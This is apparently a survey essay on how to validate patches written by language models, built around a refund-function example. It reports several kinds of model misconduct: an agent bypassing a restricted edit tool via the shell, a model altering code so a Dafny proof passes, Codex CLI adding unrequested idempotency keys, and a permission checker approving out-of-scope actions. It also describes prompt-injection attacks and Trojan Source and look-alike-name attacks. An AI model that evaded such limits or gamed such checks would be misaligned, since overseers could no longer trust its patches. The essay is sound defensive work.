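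Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*. They measured eleven kinds of unwanted behaviour, including needless changes to existing code, in two agent frameworks running an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Permission rules in the prompt barely changed the average rate, which went from 12.8% to 13.0% in smolagents and from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands. Special editing tools lowered it to 10.5% and 15.8%. When a second model picked only the rules and tools relevant to each task, the rates fell to 6.1% and 12.3%.

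One of these tools can write only inside a single function. With the combined method, unintended changes to existing code fell from 11.9% to 0.3% in smolagents, but only from 16.9% to 10.7% in OpenHands. OpenHands agents could bypass the restricted tool because they still had the ordinary file editor and the shell. To enforce an editable region, the developer has to block every other way of changing the files or check the finished patch, as the acceptance rule does.

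### When the model sees the problem and goes ahead

*VerifiQuant* (Ko, Yeh and Lin, 2026) describes a system for answering financial questions that helps to explain why a check written into a prompt can fail. For each formula, a contract lists when the formula applies, which inputs it needs, what values are plausible and which conventions the question must settle. The system checks these points in separate stages and computes a number only if every check passes. Ko and colleagues compared it with a single prompt that described the same kinds of check. They used 80 questions altered so that no number would be a valid answer, for example by removing a necessary input.

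With the single prompt, the model gave an unjustified number on 27.5% of these questions, while VerifiQuant gave one on 10.4%. The model with the single prompt named the right problem in 65.4% of cases but took the matching action in only 55.8%. Under VerifiQuant, the two figures were almost equal, at 76.7% and 75.4%.

It would be easy to conclude that running the checks as code made the difference, but two further versions show otherwise.

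| How the system received the checks | Unjustified numbers | Valid questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Described in one prompt | 27.5% | 92.9% |
| Described, in separate stages | 15.8% | 67.1% |
| Separate stages, with the contract as text | 8.8% | 74.8% |
| Contract checks run as code (VerifiQuant) | 10.4% | 84.0% |

When the model worked in separate stages and had the contract as text, it did as well as VerifiQuant on the invalid questions. Running the contract's code mainly let the system answer more of the valid questions, because programs that the model wrote itself often failed to run. Running the contract's code also left a record that an auditor can replay.

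In both text-only staged versions, however, a case ended at the first stage that failed, so once the model judged that there was a problem, it couldn't go on to answer anyway. This may account for part of the improvement, but the experiment doesn't separate it from the benefit of asking smaller questions one at a time.

Yang and colleagues found the same gap between judgement and action in Codex's permission checker, a second language model that approves or blocks the agent's proposed actions. When given the exact scope, the checker rated 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of those 76, usually because they seemed small or reversible. A fixed rule that blocks every action with a low rating would have stopped all 16, but also any permitted actions that the checker had mistakenly rated low. A limit is therefore still partly advisory when another model applies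 it and can weigh it against other considerations.

VerifiQuant's experiment tested answers to questions, not patches, so its percentages don't carry over. Ko and colleagues also built the invalid questions from the contracts. On questions that finance-trained people had labelled independently, VerifiQuant gave an unjustified number 4 times out of 46 and the single prompt 6 times, too small a difference to mean much. The design probably does carry over, which means the validator should decide each condition separately and reject the patch if any condition fails. Checking an invariant is much harder than checking one question's inputs, though.

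### When a contract makes the first attempt worse

In *Executable but Wrong*, Ding (2026) studied programs that play music, where a request can contain exact promises such as a drum beat on every quarter of a cycle. Ding's system, StruSpec, writes these promises as a contract, runs the program and compares the resulting notes with the contract. Given only the request, models met every promise in 23.17% of 2,400 first attempts. When Ding added a correct contract to the prompt, the rate fell to 18.67%.

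The requests in this experiment already included all the promises, so the contract gave the models no new information. Ding suggests that it added a second notation for them to translate and reconcile with the first, but didn't test this explanation. The contract helped with the timing of notes but hurt badly on tempo, and it had almost no effect on one of the four models.

The same kind of contract also helped models repair faulty programs. Ding took 600 faulty programs and gave a model either a general message that something was wrong or a precise report from the executed check. The report listed the broken promise, the note that broke it, the code responsible and the promises that the repair must preserve. With the precise report, one model repaired 16.0% of the programs instead of 5.2%, and another repaired 19.2% instead of 4.3%, but most programs stayed broken. StruSpec reran every repair,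 so the model couldn't pass just by declaring the program fixed.

Extra rules can also do harm when they conflict with the task. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents a one-page rules file. One rule called for idempotency keys, which let a server recognise a repeated request, and another instructed the agent to do exactly what the task specified. The tasks didn't call for such keys, but Codex CLI added them, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents followed the task, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

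The results from Boundary Contracts, VerifiQuant and StruSpec are compatible because the contracts served different purposes. A Boundary Contract gave the agent information missing from the request, such as which test file had to change, and the patches improved. StruSpec's contract repeated the request, and first attempts got worse. After a failure, StruSpec could report what the program had done wrong, which no prompt could have contained. VerifiQuant's stages kept the model from continuing once it had found a problem.

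The developer in the refund example should therefore tell the model which function it may edit and that it may change at most ten lines, since the model can't infer either limit. The validator should still check both limits. If a patch turns ≤ into ≥, the most useful reply is a concrete example of the failure: with 5,000 cents paid and 4,000 already refunded, a request for 2,000 raises `refunded` to 6,000.

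## What can be learned from the text of a patch alone?

A validator can find many faults in a patch before running any code. Checks on the text are quick, need no test data and give the same result every time. Each of the four checks below rules out a specific kind of fault, but each also accepts a wrong version of the refund function.

| Check | What it rules out | A wrong patch that passes |
|---|---|---|
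| The patch applies | Edits to text that the file doesn't contain | Delete the colon after `paid` |
| The result parses | Ungrammatical text | Write `amuont` for `amount` |
| Names and types resolve | Undefined names, values of the wrong type | Write `pay(amount, customer)`, if both are whole numbers |
| Edits stay in the editable region | Changes to any text outside the refund function | Add `close_account(customer)` after the payment |

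The patch with the missing colon fails the second check and the one with the misspelling fails the third, but the last two patches pass all four checks. If the shop identifies customers by number and customer 731 asks for 2,000 cents, the patch with the swapped arguments pays 731 cents to customer 2,000.

### Applying the patch

A unified diff, the format that Git uses, gives line numbers for each passage it changes. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) found that models at Meta sometimes made up these numbers, including some for lines that didn't exist. The paper also tested a search-and-replace format, in which the model quotes the old passage and then writes the new one. On 210 repair tasks with detailed instructions, Llama-405B made the failing test pass in 53% of cases with search-and-replace and 30% with unified diffs. The gap may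 be smaller for current models, although the study of access-control repairs described earlier still found many diffs that failed to apply.

In the search-and-replace format, the quoted passage must occur exactly once in the file. Suppose the shop's file also has a function for exchanges that contains the line `refunded += amount`. A tool that takes the first match could edit the wrong function, whereas a strict tool rejects the patch until the model quotes enough text to identify a single place. Unified diffs have a similar weakness, because the standard `patch` program can move a change to another line, or ignore a mismatch in the surrounding lines, to make it fit. The validator should therefore run its later checks on the resulting file, since the diff may describe a different place from the one that changed.

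### Names and types

Once the text parses, a compiler can connect each name to its definition and check that each value has the type its use requires. In Python and similar languages, an undefined name causes an error only when the program reaches that line, so the validator needs a separate type checker.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, apply a compiler's checks to code that a model writes while the program is running. The developer puts a special call into a Scala program, with a task in ordinary words and the type of result the program needs. When the program reaches this call, the model writes code for the task, and the compiler checks the code as if a developer had written it at that point. The code can use only the names and tools available there. If the check fails, none of the code runs, and the model receives the compiler's errors and tries again. (The generated code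 does a job once and leaves the source file alone, but a validator could check a patch the same way.)

In one example, the variable `balance` holds 100, and the task is to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a whole number. The model's first line subtracts the 50, but its second line returns text. The compiler rejects both lines before either runs, so `balance` is still 100. A system that found the error only while running the code would already have subtracted the 50, and a second attempt might subtract another 50.

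Code can pass a type checker and still be incorrect, as Zhao and colleagues point out. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the code that the best-scoring model wrote, but the agent answered only 27.1% of the questions correctly. Many of the wrong answers probably came from poor searches, which no type checker could have caught.

The checks can also reduce the number of tasks a model completes. On 392 customer-service tasks, the same model solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% when it called the tools directly. That 14-percentage-point gap is large, though Zhao and colleagues describe the results as on par. They suspect that models have seen less Scala than Python in training. With a weaker model, the compiler rejected 89% of the code written for the telecoms tasks. A strict check keeps bad code from running however capable the model is, but a model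 that can't satisfy the check can't complete its tasks.

Types can also limit what code may do. With capture checking, an experimental Scala feature, code can use the network or a file only if it has a value that grants access, and each function's type shows which of these values it needs. A patch to Mailspring could reach the network without a forbidden import by calling one of the program's own modules. If Mailspring used capture checking throughout, the types of that module's functions would show the network access, and the compiler would reject a call from code that lacked the value granting it.

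Zhao and colleagues tested this protection with planted instructions that tried to turn the agent against its user. Across two models, 8 of 1,898 attacks succeeded. The types can't stop an attacker who gets the model to misuse access that the task requires. For example, the refund function has to be able to pay customers, so a patch that pays them twice passes the type check. Code can also get around the check by looking up functions by name at run time or by starting an external program. Scala has a safe mode that forbids both, and Zhao and colleagues recommend turning it on.

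The results of text checks are also useful to the model. Maddila and colleagues gave an agent 123 real test failures to repair. It solved 28.5% of them without feedback, 34.1% with reports from static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, and 43.9% with the results of running the tests. With both kinds of feedback, it solved 42.3%, no better than with test results alone. The test results had an advantage because the same tests decided whether a repair counted as a success.

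### Why compare trees?

The region check compares the old program with the new one, and it works better on syntax trees than on lines. A parser turns the refund function into a tree like this:

```
if
├── ≤
│   ├── +
│   │   ├── refunded
│   │   └── amount
│   └── paid
└── body
    ├── refunded += amount
    └── pay(customer, amount)
```

If a patch changes ≤ to ≥, a line comparison shows one line deleted and another added. *FixMiner* (2018) points out that this doesn't identify the kind of change, such as replacing one quoted string with another. A syntax-tree comparison shows an update to a single node, the comparison operator. GumTree, a widely used tool, first matches the nodes of the old tree with those of the new. *A Structural Model for Contextual Code Changes* (2020) explains that this matching then yields a list of nodes to move, delete, update or insert. According to *BDiff* (2025),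 evaluations found GumTree's output often easier to understand than that of Unix `diff`.

A tree comparison also ignores layout changes, such as spreading the condition over two lines, because they don't alter the tree.

The tree helps the region check mainly by showing where a function ends. Suppose the shop's program is in Python, which marks the body of a function by indentation, and the developer has declared the lines of the refund function editable. A patch replaces the last of these lines, a call to `pay`, with the same call and, below it, an unindented `orders.clear()`. Both new lines fall within the permitted range. But the second is outside the function, so Python runs it when loading the file and empties the shop's list of orders, even if no one has asked for a refund. The tree shows that this statement is outside the refund function and therefore outside the editable region.

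The validator can do this check without working out which edits the model made. Write P∖R for the syntax tree of P with the editable region cut out and a placeholder in the gap. The region condition then becomes

$$P \setminus R = Q \setminus R$$

so the validator cuts the refund function out of both versions and requires the remainders to be identical. This avoids a difficulty with lists of edits, since more than one list can turn the same old tree into the same new one. If a patch swaps two statements, for instance, either of them could be the one that moved.

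Many parsers leave comments out of the syntax tree. This is usually harmless because comments don't run, but some are instructions to other tools. A comment beginning `eslint-disable` turns off ESLint's rules for the code that follows, so a validator that relies on ESLint must also look for new comments of this kind.

### Code that must stay exactly the same

Sometimes the developer wants the model to add only annotations that help prove a program correct, and to leave the program unchanged. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which tries to prove that a program meets its specification. The verifier often needs annotations to find the proof. The most important are loop invariants, statements that hold before the loop starts and after each pass through it. These annotations have no effect when the program runs, so the developer can let the model add any number of them.

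Models sometimes change the program instead. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) gives an example in which the original code sets `b := a+1` before a loop. The model added the invariant a ≤ b ≤ n, which fails if a equals n, because b then starts at n + 1. The model also changed the assignment to `b := a`, which removes this obstacle to the proof because b then starts at n. Any proof would now be about a different program, whose loop begins by testing an element that the original skips. The correct solution keeps `b := a+1` and uses an invariant that allows b to be n + 1 only when a equals n.

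DafnyPro catches this with a diff-checker. Let P be the original program and Q the model's version. The diff-checker removes the added annotations from Q and accepts only if

$$\text{strip}(Q) = P$$

In the example, the stripped program still contains `b := a`, so the two programs differ and the diff-checker rejects the attempt before it reaches the verifier.

The diff-checker finds the annotations with Dafny's own parser, which matters because an invariant can run over several lines. Earlier researchers had used improvised methods to remove annotations from the programs in DafnyBench, a standard collection for this task. In one program, this deleted only the first line of an invariant, leaving the rest as invalid syntax. Banerjee and colleagues found compilation errors in 70 of the 782 programs and used their diff-checker to repair them all.

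DafnyPro verified 86% of DafnyBench using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with up to ten attempts per program. That model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only other large model tested, were already old when the paper appeared in January 2026, so the results can't show how often current models alter a program to make its proof succeed.

The diff-checker establishes more than an ordinary region check does. Annotations don't run, so two programs that differ only in their annotations behave the same on every input, and no tests are needed to show this. But the developer must choose carefully which annotations to allow. Dafny's `assume` statement, for example, makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. If the model could add `assume false`, the verifier would accept anything after it, because every statement follows from a false one. The specification must also stay unchanged, or the model could weaken it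 to make the proof easier.

### Unchanged text, changed behaviour

An ordinary editable region contains code that runs, so a change there can affect the rest of the program even if no other text changes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *SYNAPSE* when repairing skills, which are documents that tell an agent in ordinary language how to do a certain kind of task.

Synapse divides a skill into instructions and records where each one begins and ends. The model that proposes repairs can't rewrite the document freely. It must choose a target, such as an instruction or a condition, then an operation allowed for that kind of target, and then supply the new content. Synapse checks this typed edit and makes the change itself. If the target runs from position α up to position β in the skill S, and the replacement text is c, the new skill is

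$$S' = S[0,\alpha)\cdot c\cdot S[\beta,|S|)$$

where the dots join the pieces together. Synapse takes the first and last pieces directly from the old document, so every instruction outside the target keeps its text whatever the model writes. The validator doesn't have to search for stray edits, because the model has no means of making them.

One skill included an instruction to leave out units when reading a value from a document. When a document gave a company's turnover as "41,809.82 crores", the agent dropped "crores" (a crore is ten million). After Synapse rewrote this one instruction, the agent gave the full amount. But the same edit added a comma after "Pounds" in the agent's answer about a receipt, so that answer no longer matched the expected text. The agent had not reported using the edited instruction on the receipt. Synapse found the failure because it also reran tests that involved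 neighbouring instructions. It still accepted the patch because the new skill passed more tests than the old one on a separate set.

In two recorded runs, Synapse correctly wrote all 37 well-typed patches back into the document, but only 19 fixed at least one of the failures that had prompted them.

Effects are easier to trace in program code than in a skill, which a language model interprets. After a patch to the refund function, a validator can search the shop's program for every function that reads `refunded` and run the tests for those functions. It could also use typed edits for code, such as one that lets the model replace only the comparison operator. The model then couldn't delete the payment or close the customer's account, but it could still change ≤ to ≥.

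### Two readers of the same text

All these checks depend on the validator reading the text in the same way as the software that runs it. The two readings can differ even when both programs accept the text. Python 2 computes `7 / 2` as 3, and Python 3 computes it as 3.5, so a validator that uses the wrong version may approve a calculation that the shop's software will never perform. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a paper on the security of the software around coding agents, describes the same problem with network addresses. A name can lead to a public server when the security check looks it up and to a private one when the program connects. The validator should therefore use the same parser, version and settings as the real program, and the program should run exactly the file that the validator checked.

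A reviewer can also see something different from what the compiler reads. *Trojan Source*, which Boucher and Anderson released in 2021, shows how an attacker can arrange this. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, includes invisible characters that change the order in which a line appears on the screen, so that people can mix languages such as English and Arabic, which run in opposite directions. Most compilers accept these characters inside comments and quoted text. An attacker can therefore make code that is inside a comment in the file appear on the screen after the comment has ended. This works because Unicode orders text by lines and paragraphs, without regard to where a programming language ends a comment, as Red Hat's *Prevent Trojan Source attacks with GCC 12* (2022) explains.

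Invisible characters in the refund function could make the test `refunded + amount ≤ paid` look like code to a reviewer while the compiler skips it as a comment. The shop would then pay every refund request in full, whatever the customer had paid. Boucher and Anderson built working examples of such attacks in twelve languages, including C, Java, JavaScript and Python. A validator that uses the compiler's own parser would read the text correctly and produce a syntax tree without the condition. The risk is that a person approves the patch based on what the screen shows. No one involved in the patch needs to intend an attack, because the invisible characters survive copying and pasting, and a model might reproduce them from a web page.

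Compilers handle these characters in different ways. Boucher and Anderson report in the 2023 version of their paper that the Rust compiler rejects them with an error, while the Java team considers the problem one for code editors. The developers of LLVM, the project behind the C compiler Clang, put their checks in a separate tool, clang-tidy. GCC, another widely used C compiler, has warned about the characters since version 12, although its developers wrote in *Implement warning for Unicode bidi override characters* (2021), "This is not a compiler bug." According to LWN's *Malcolm* (2022), GCC by default warns only about control characters without a matching closing character, but a stricter setting covers all of them. A warning doesn't stop the compiler, so a validator has to treat it as a failure.

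A simpler rule is for the validator to reject any patch that adds one of these characters. Developers who need them in the program's output can write them as visible escape codes. GitHub searched more than a billion commits for unclosed control characters in comments and quoted text and found them in 7,444, about seven in a million. Nearly all of those commits were harmless, so the rule would reject some harmless patches, but rarely.

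Banning these characters doesn't stop a patch from using letters that look alike. Boucher and Anderson defined two functions whose names both looked like `sayHello`, one with a Latin H and the other with its Cyrillic look-alike. This worked in ten of the twelve languages. A patch could call a false `pay` in the same way. The name check rejects the call if no such function exists, and the region check prevents the patch from defining one elsewhere in the program. However, many languages allow functions inside functions, so the patch could define the false `pay` inside the refund function and pass both checks. A validator can prevent this by requiring every name in the patch to use only the 26 letters of English, digits and underscores. Rejecting names that mix alphabets wouldn't be enough, because all three letters of `pay` have Cyrillic look-alikes and the false name could be entirely Cyrillic.

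## How can a validator test whether a declared property survives the patch?

All the text checks accept a patch that turns ≤ into ≥ in the refund function. To reject it, a validator needs evidence about what the new program does when it runs. No validator can get complete evidence for every possible program, but this limit matters less than it seems for most patches a developer would want.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

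Rice's theorem covers properties that depend on what a program computes, not on how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953), Rice proved this for programs that list whole numbers. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) points out that the theorem applies to many things a validator might check, such as whether a program uses memory safely or whether two programs behave the same.

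The refund invariant, 0 ≤ refunded ≤ paid, shows why. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Take any program A that doesn't touch the shop's data, and any input x, and suppose a patch replaces the body of the refund function with this:

```
run A on x
refunded = paid + 1
```

If A stops on x, the second line runs and breaks the invariant. If A runs forever, the function never returns, so it never leaves the shop in a state that breaks the invariant. A validator that was always right about such patches could therefore decide whether A stops on x, and Turing showed that no program can do this for every A and x.

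A validator can still avoid every false accept by rejecting any patch it can't prove preserves the declared property, but it will then reject some good patches too. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows how many such mistakes a filter on language model output must make. If no procedure can decide which outputs a policy forbids, a filter that blocks all the forbidden ones must also block infinitely many permitted ones. If it wrongly blocked only finitely many, someone could list them as exceptions, and the corrected filter would decide the policy after all.

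A validator that makes infinitely many mistakes can still make them rarely. Amer and colleagues note that their result sets no minimum above zero for the average error rate. A shop has no use for a refund function that first runs an arbitrary program, so it loses little if the validator rejects all such patches. Rice also remarked that special methods exist for particular functions. The refund function has no loops and uses only addition and comparison, so a few lines of arithmetic show whether the declared property survives the patch.

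The model can help by supplying a proof that the patched program still has the declared property. *Grading the Graders* (2026) explains that a procedure can always check a given proof against the rules of logic, even though no procedure can decide every property of every program. The model can use any method to find the proof, since a bad proof fails the check. A model's prediction that the property holds is a poor substitute for a proof. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, the best models predicted whether programs stop almost as accurately as specialised tools did, but were much worse at producing valid proofs of their answers.

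The methods below differ in what a pass and a failure mean.

| Method | If the patch passes | If the patch fails |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime assertion | The property has held in real use so far | A real run broke it |
| Tests | It held on the chosen inputs | At least one chosen input broke it |
| Sampled check | It held on the sampled inputs | At least one sampled input broke it |
| Model checking | It holds in every reachable state of a model | Some run of the model breaks it |
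| Proof | It holds for every input, under the proof's assumptions | Nobody has found a proof, and the patch may still be correct |
| Comparison with the old program | Both versions agreed on the inputs compared | They differ somewhere, perhaps on purpose |

In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write Rust programs together with proofs. Their verifier accepts only programs that meet the specification, but it sometimes rejects correct ones. They trained the model only on accepted programs, because penalizing each rejection could have penalized correct programs.

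### Assertions and tests

A runtime assertion evaluates the property while the program runs and stops the program if the property is false. In *Design by contract with Groovy™*, King (2026) compares this with proofs by the Dafny verifier. Dafny proves a property for all inputs before the program runs, whereas an assertion in the Groovy language checks it only for the inputs that occur.

In the refund function, it matters where the assertion goes:

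```
if refunded + amount ≤ paid:
    assert 0 ≤ refunded + amount ≤ paid
    refunded += amount
    pay(customer, amount)
```

Placed here, the assertion stops a bad refund before the function records or pays anything. If it came after the last line, it would report the error only after the refund had been paid.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a check, because the check doesn't have to predict what the program will do. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce a ban on particular actions exactly if it sees every action and can stop each one before it happens. For example, software that handles all the shop's payments could add up what each customer has received and block any payment that would bring the total above what the customer paid.

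An assertion gives a validator no reason to accept a patch, though, because it isn't checked until the patch is in service. If a patch turns ≤ into ≥, the assertion prevents overpayments, but customers who ask for an ordinary partial refund get nothing. Developers can also turn assertions off to make a program faster, as King mentions, but then they lose the protection.

Tests produce a result earlier, on inputs that someone has chosen. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) call such tests invariants in *BountyBench*, although a test covers only certain runs and an invariant under the acceptance rule must hold for all of them. They collected 40 security flaws from 25 real systems, and someone had earned a reward for each flaw. An agent had to repair each one. Evaluation software then restarted the system with the new code, ran the invariants and tried a known exploit.

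One of these systems is Lunary, a platform for AI developers, which had a flaw that let users delete other organisations' projects. A successful patch added a condition to the database command so that it deleted only projects belonging to the user's own organisation. The invariants tested whether the server still responded, the data was intact, and users could still register, log in and manage their projects.

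If Zhang and colleagues had tested the patches only against the exploits, they would have accepted several harmful ones. OpenAI's Codex agent with the model o4-mini stopped the exploit in 39 cases, but 3 of those patches broke something else and failed the invariants. A simpler agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped it in 34 cases, but 10 of its patches failed in the same way. These models are old now, so the proportions may well have changed. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that hand-written invariants and exploits can miss a fault, so some of the accepted patches may be bad too.

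*PATCHEVAL* (2025) describes a patch of this kind. The flaw let an attacker bypass a login by planting a false entry in a cache, which stores recent results under keys. The model's patch blocked the recorded attack, but it also removed the password from the key, which disrupted normal logins. The program's unit tests failed, so a validator that ran them as well as the recorded attack would have rejected the patch.

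A model can also fit a patch to the one attack it has seen. In *P2Patch* (2026), a second agent attacks each patched program, looking for a different exploit of the same flaw. It found one in 41% of runs after the patch had blocked the original exploit. Each new exploit becomes a permanent test that the final patch has to pass. A test written in response to the patch is therefore more useful than rerunning the test the model already had.

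Some properties concern the order or timing of events, so a validator cannot check them by looking at a single state. For example, a shop's rule might be to pay each approved refund within three days. Töpfer, Plášil and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-based Automated Verification in Vibe Coding of CAS Adaptation*, write such requirements in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. They had language models write the control code for small adaptive systems. One system is a game in which villagers have 30 turns to kill a dragon. The villagers must attack at least once in the first 15 turns, and the farmers must stay in the village.

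A checker follows each run and stops it at the first violation. The model then receives a report of the violation and writes a new version, and a few rounds were usually enough. Töpfer and colleagues start the game from several positions, such as one with no warriors, because a single start would exercise only part of the code. They fix the random seed for each start so that they can repeat the run exactly, but this means each start tests only one sequence of the dragon's moves.

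A deadline also makes a requirement easier to test. If the shop promises only to pay each refund eventually, no finite test can show a violation, because the payment might still come later.

### How many samples are enough?

A validator can draw test inputs at random instead of using inputs chosen by hand. VerifiQuant, Ko and colleagues' system for financial questions, does this when it repairs a formula. The contract for a loan formula, for example, declares that a user may mean the interest rate as a decimal or as a percentage. If the choice changes the calculation, VerifiQuant can patch the formula's code. The contract also declares how the patch must change the numbers, and the validator checks this relation on five sampled sets of inputs.

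To test this method, Ko and colleagues made 906 faulty versions of correct repairs. They left out 27 that still computed the right result. The validator rejected 859 of the remaining 879 (97.7%) and accepted 20.

| Fault | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Extra function call | 179 of 179 | 0 |
| Syntax tree too large | 179 of 179 | 0 |
| Wrong operator | 159 of 163 | 4 |
| Wrong coefficient | 152 of 155 | 3 |
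| Wrong variable | 29 of 32 | 3 |
| Repair that changes nothing | 161 of 171 | 10 |

The overall figure somewhat overstates how well the sampling works, because a check on the syntax tree can catch the first two kinds of fault without running anything. Among the other four kinds, the validator rejected 501 of 521, or 96.2%.

Most of the 20 false accepts involved code behind a condition that none of the five inputs met. A repair that changes nothing can pass in these cases because a correct repair wouldn't have changed the result on those inputs either.

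The arithmetic explains why five inputs are too few. If each random input reaches a branch with probability p, then n independent inputs all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

For p = 0.1 and n = 5, the chance that every sample misses the branch is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. It takes 29 samples to have at least a 95% chance of reaching the branch, because 29 is the smallest n for which 0.9ⁿ is below 0.05. If only one input in a thousand reaches the branch, the same chance takes 2,995 samples.

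A test can run the changed code without exposing the fault. Suppose a patch changes the refund condition to `refunded + amount ≤ paid + 1`. For an order of 5,000 cents with no earlier refunds, the patch goes wrong only when the customer asks for exactly 5,001. If the validator draws amounts uniformly between 1 and 10,000, it needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of drawing 5,001. A tester who knows that faults often occur at boundaries would try 5,000 and 5,001 first and find the fault.

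With little effort, a validator can do much better than five blind samples. It can record which branches its inputs reach, add inputs near the boundary values in each condition, and pass a patch only after testing every changed branch.

It should also draw new samples for each attempt. Ko and colleagues assume that nobody fits patches to the sampled inputs, but a model that sees the same five inputs after every failure might do so without any bad intent. Even with new samples, retries add up. If each faulty attempt had a 2.3% chance of passing, as in the audit, at least one of ten independent faulty attempts would pass about 21% of the time. (The audit used artificial faults, so the rate for patches that models write could be higher or lower.)

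### Checking every state of a model

If the number of states is small enough, the validator can check all of them instead of sampling. A model checker does this by exploring every state that a finite model of the program can reach. If we consider only orders of up to 100 cents, 5,151 combinations of `paid` and `refunded` satisfy the invariant, and each can be tested with 100 positive amounts up to the same limit. A computer can try all 515,100 cases almost instantly.

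If no tested case breaks the invariant, the property holds for every order of up to one euro and every request of up to one euro. The test does not cover larger orders, so a patch that skipped the refund check whenever `paid` exceeded 100 would pass. To cover them, the developer needs either a separate argument that larger orders behave like small ones or a model checker that represents sets of states as formulas.

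Some model checkers also compute probabilities. Suppose the bank's server fails on one attempt in ten, independently each time, and the shop tries each payment twice. The payment goes through with probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. A patch that removes the second attempt keeps `refunded` between 0 and `paid` but lowers this probability to 0.9. A validator can reject the patch if the developer has declared a minimum of, say, 0.95.

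*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) applies such checks to controllers that language models write. In one task, a simulated robot must visit three goals on a grid in the right order and avoid a moving obstacle. The robot moves in the chosen direction 70% of the time, slips left 15% of the time and slips right 15% of the time. The language model writes an ordered list of rules for choosing moves. The model checker PRISM then computes the worst-case probability that the robot meets each requirement, across any choices the rules leave open.

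In their example, the robot has to reach the second goal before the third with probability at least 0.8. On a new map, a stored controller achieves only 0.793, so the system rejects it and asks the language model for a new one. The new controller achieves 0.822, and the system accepts it. Simulation would have trouble showing that the stored controller falls short, because with roughly 13,000 runs, the gap between 0.793 and 0.8 would be only about twice the standard error. PRISM's numerical methods aren't exact either, but they give upper and lower bounds on the probability, and the system accepts a controller only if the less favourable bound meets the requirement.

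The model can also use PRISM's results to repair its rules. One earlier controller avoided the obstacle with a probability of 0.187, when the requirement was 0.7. The feedback listed a position from which many runs failed and the rule that had allowed the risky move. In the next controller, the model added a condition that excluded such moves on every map.

A controller passed on about 90% of the grid-world maps that the models had not seen, compared with at most 77% for other methods of making reusable controllers. A pass applies only to that map, so the system checks again before each new run. Checking a stored controller was 15 to 103 times faster than having PRISM compute a new strategy for the map. If no controller passes, the system postpones the run or, for some tasks, has PRISM compute a strategy.

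The guarantee applies to the model of the robot, so if the wheels wear down and the real robot slips on half its moves, the figure of 0.822 no longer holds, even though nobody has changed the code.

### A proof for the refund function

A proof can cover orders of every size. The usual method is to show that the invariant is inductive, which means that it holds at the start and that every step of the program preserves it. Write I for the invariant, s₀ for the starting state and s → s′ for a single step. The two things to prove are

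$$I(s_0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(s)\ \land\ (s \to s') \;\Rightarrow\; I(s')$$

The first is easy for the refund function. When a customer places an order, `refunded` is 0 and `paid` is at least 0, so 0 ≤ refunded ≤ paid.

For the second, assume that the invariant holds before a call. If the condition in the function's first line is false, nothing changes and the invariant still holds. If it is true, the new value of `refunded` is refunded + amount, so we have to show

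$$0 \;\le\; \text{refunded} + \text{amount} \;\le\; \text{paid}$$

The condition in the original function, `refunded + amount ≤ paid`, guarantees the right half, `refunded ≤ paid`. The left half, `0 ≤ refunded`, depends on the earlier assumption that `amount` is positive. Without that assumption, a request for −500 on an order with 5,000 cents paid and nothing refunded sets `refunded` to −500. If `pay` ignores negative sums, the customer can then request 5,500 cents, because −500 + 5,500 is 5,000, and the shop pays out 500 cents more than it received.

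The developer can prove for every caller that `amount` is positive, or the function can check it:

```
if amount > 0 and refunded + amount ≤ paid:
    refunded += amount
    pay(customer, amount)
```

The proof now succeeds. Since `amount` is positive, `refunded + amount` is larger than `refunded`, which was at least 0 before the call. The upper bound still follows from the condition.

A verifier such as Dafny does this automatically. *Assured Automatic Programming via Large Language Models* (Mirchev, Costea and colleagues, 2024) explains that the verifier assumes the preconditions, turns the code into logical formulas, and sends these to a solver. For the refund function, the solver looks for whole numbers that satisfy the invariant and the condition but break the inequality above. If no such numbers exist, the step is proved. For the original function, the solver can find −500, which makes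 a useful error message for the model.

The verifier needs more help from the programmer with loops, because the number of passes isn't known in advance. King's example computes n × m by adding m to a total n times. The programmer states the loop invariant that the total is i × m after i passes. This is true at the start, when both i and the total are 0, and each pass preserves it, since adding m to i × m gives (i + 1) × m. The loop ends when i = n, so the total is then n × m.

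A correct patch can also fail because the declared invariant is too weak to support its own proof. Suppose a model wants to save the refundable remainder with each order, so that the shop can display it:

```
if remaining is missing:
    remaining = paid
if amount > 0 and amount ≤ remaining:
    refunded += amount
    remaining -= amount
    pay(customer, amount)
```

This works for a new order because the first call sets `remaining` to the full payment and each refund reduces it. But a verifier given only 0 ≤ refunded ≤ paid must also check an order with 5,000 cents paid, 4,000 refunded and no saved remainder. That state satisfies the declared invariant, but a request for 5,000 would raise `refunded` to 9,000, so the verifier rejects the patch.

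The model can solve this by strengthening the invariant with the condition that either `remaining` is missing and `refunded` is 0, or `remaining` equals paid − refunded. Every new order satisfies this condition and every call preserves it, so the verifier accepts. Letting the model add such conditions is normally safe because the verifier has to prove them as well.

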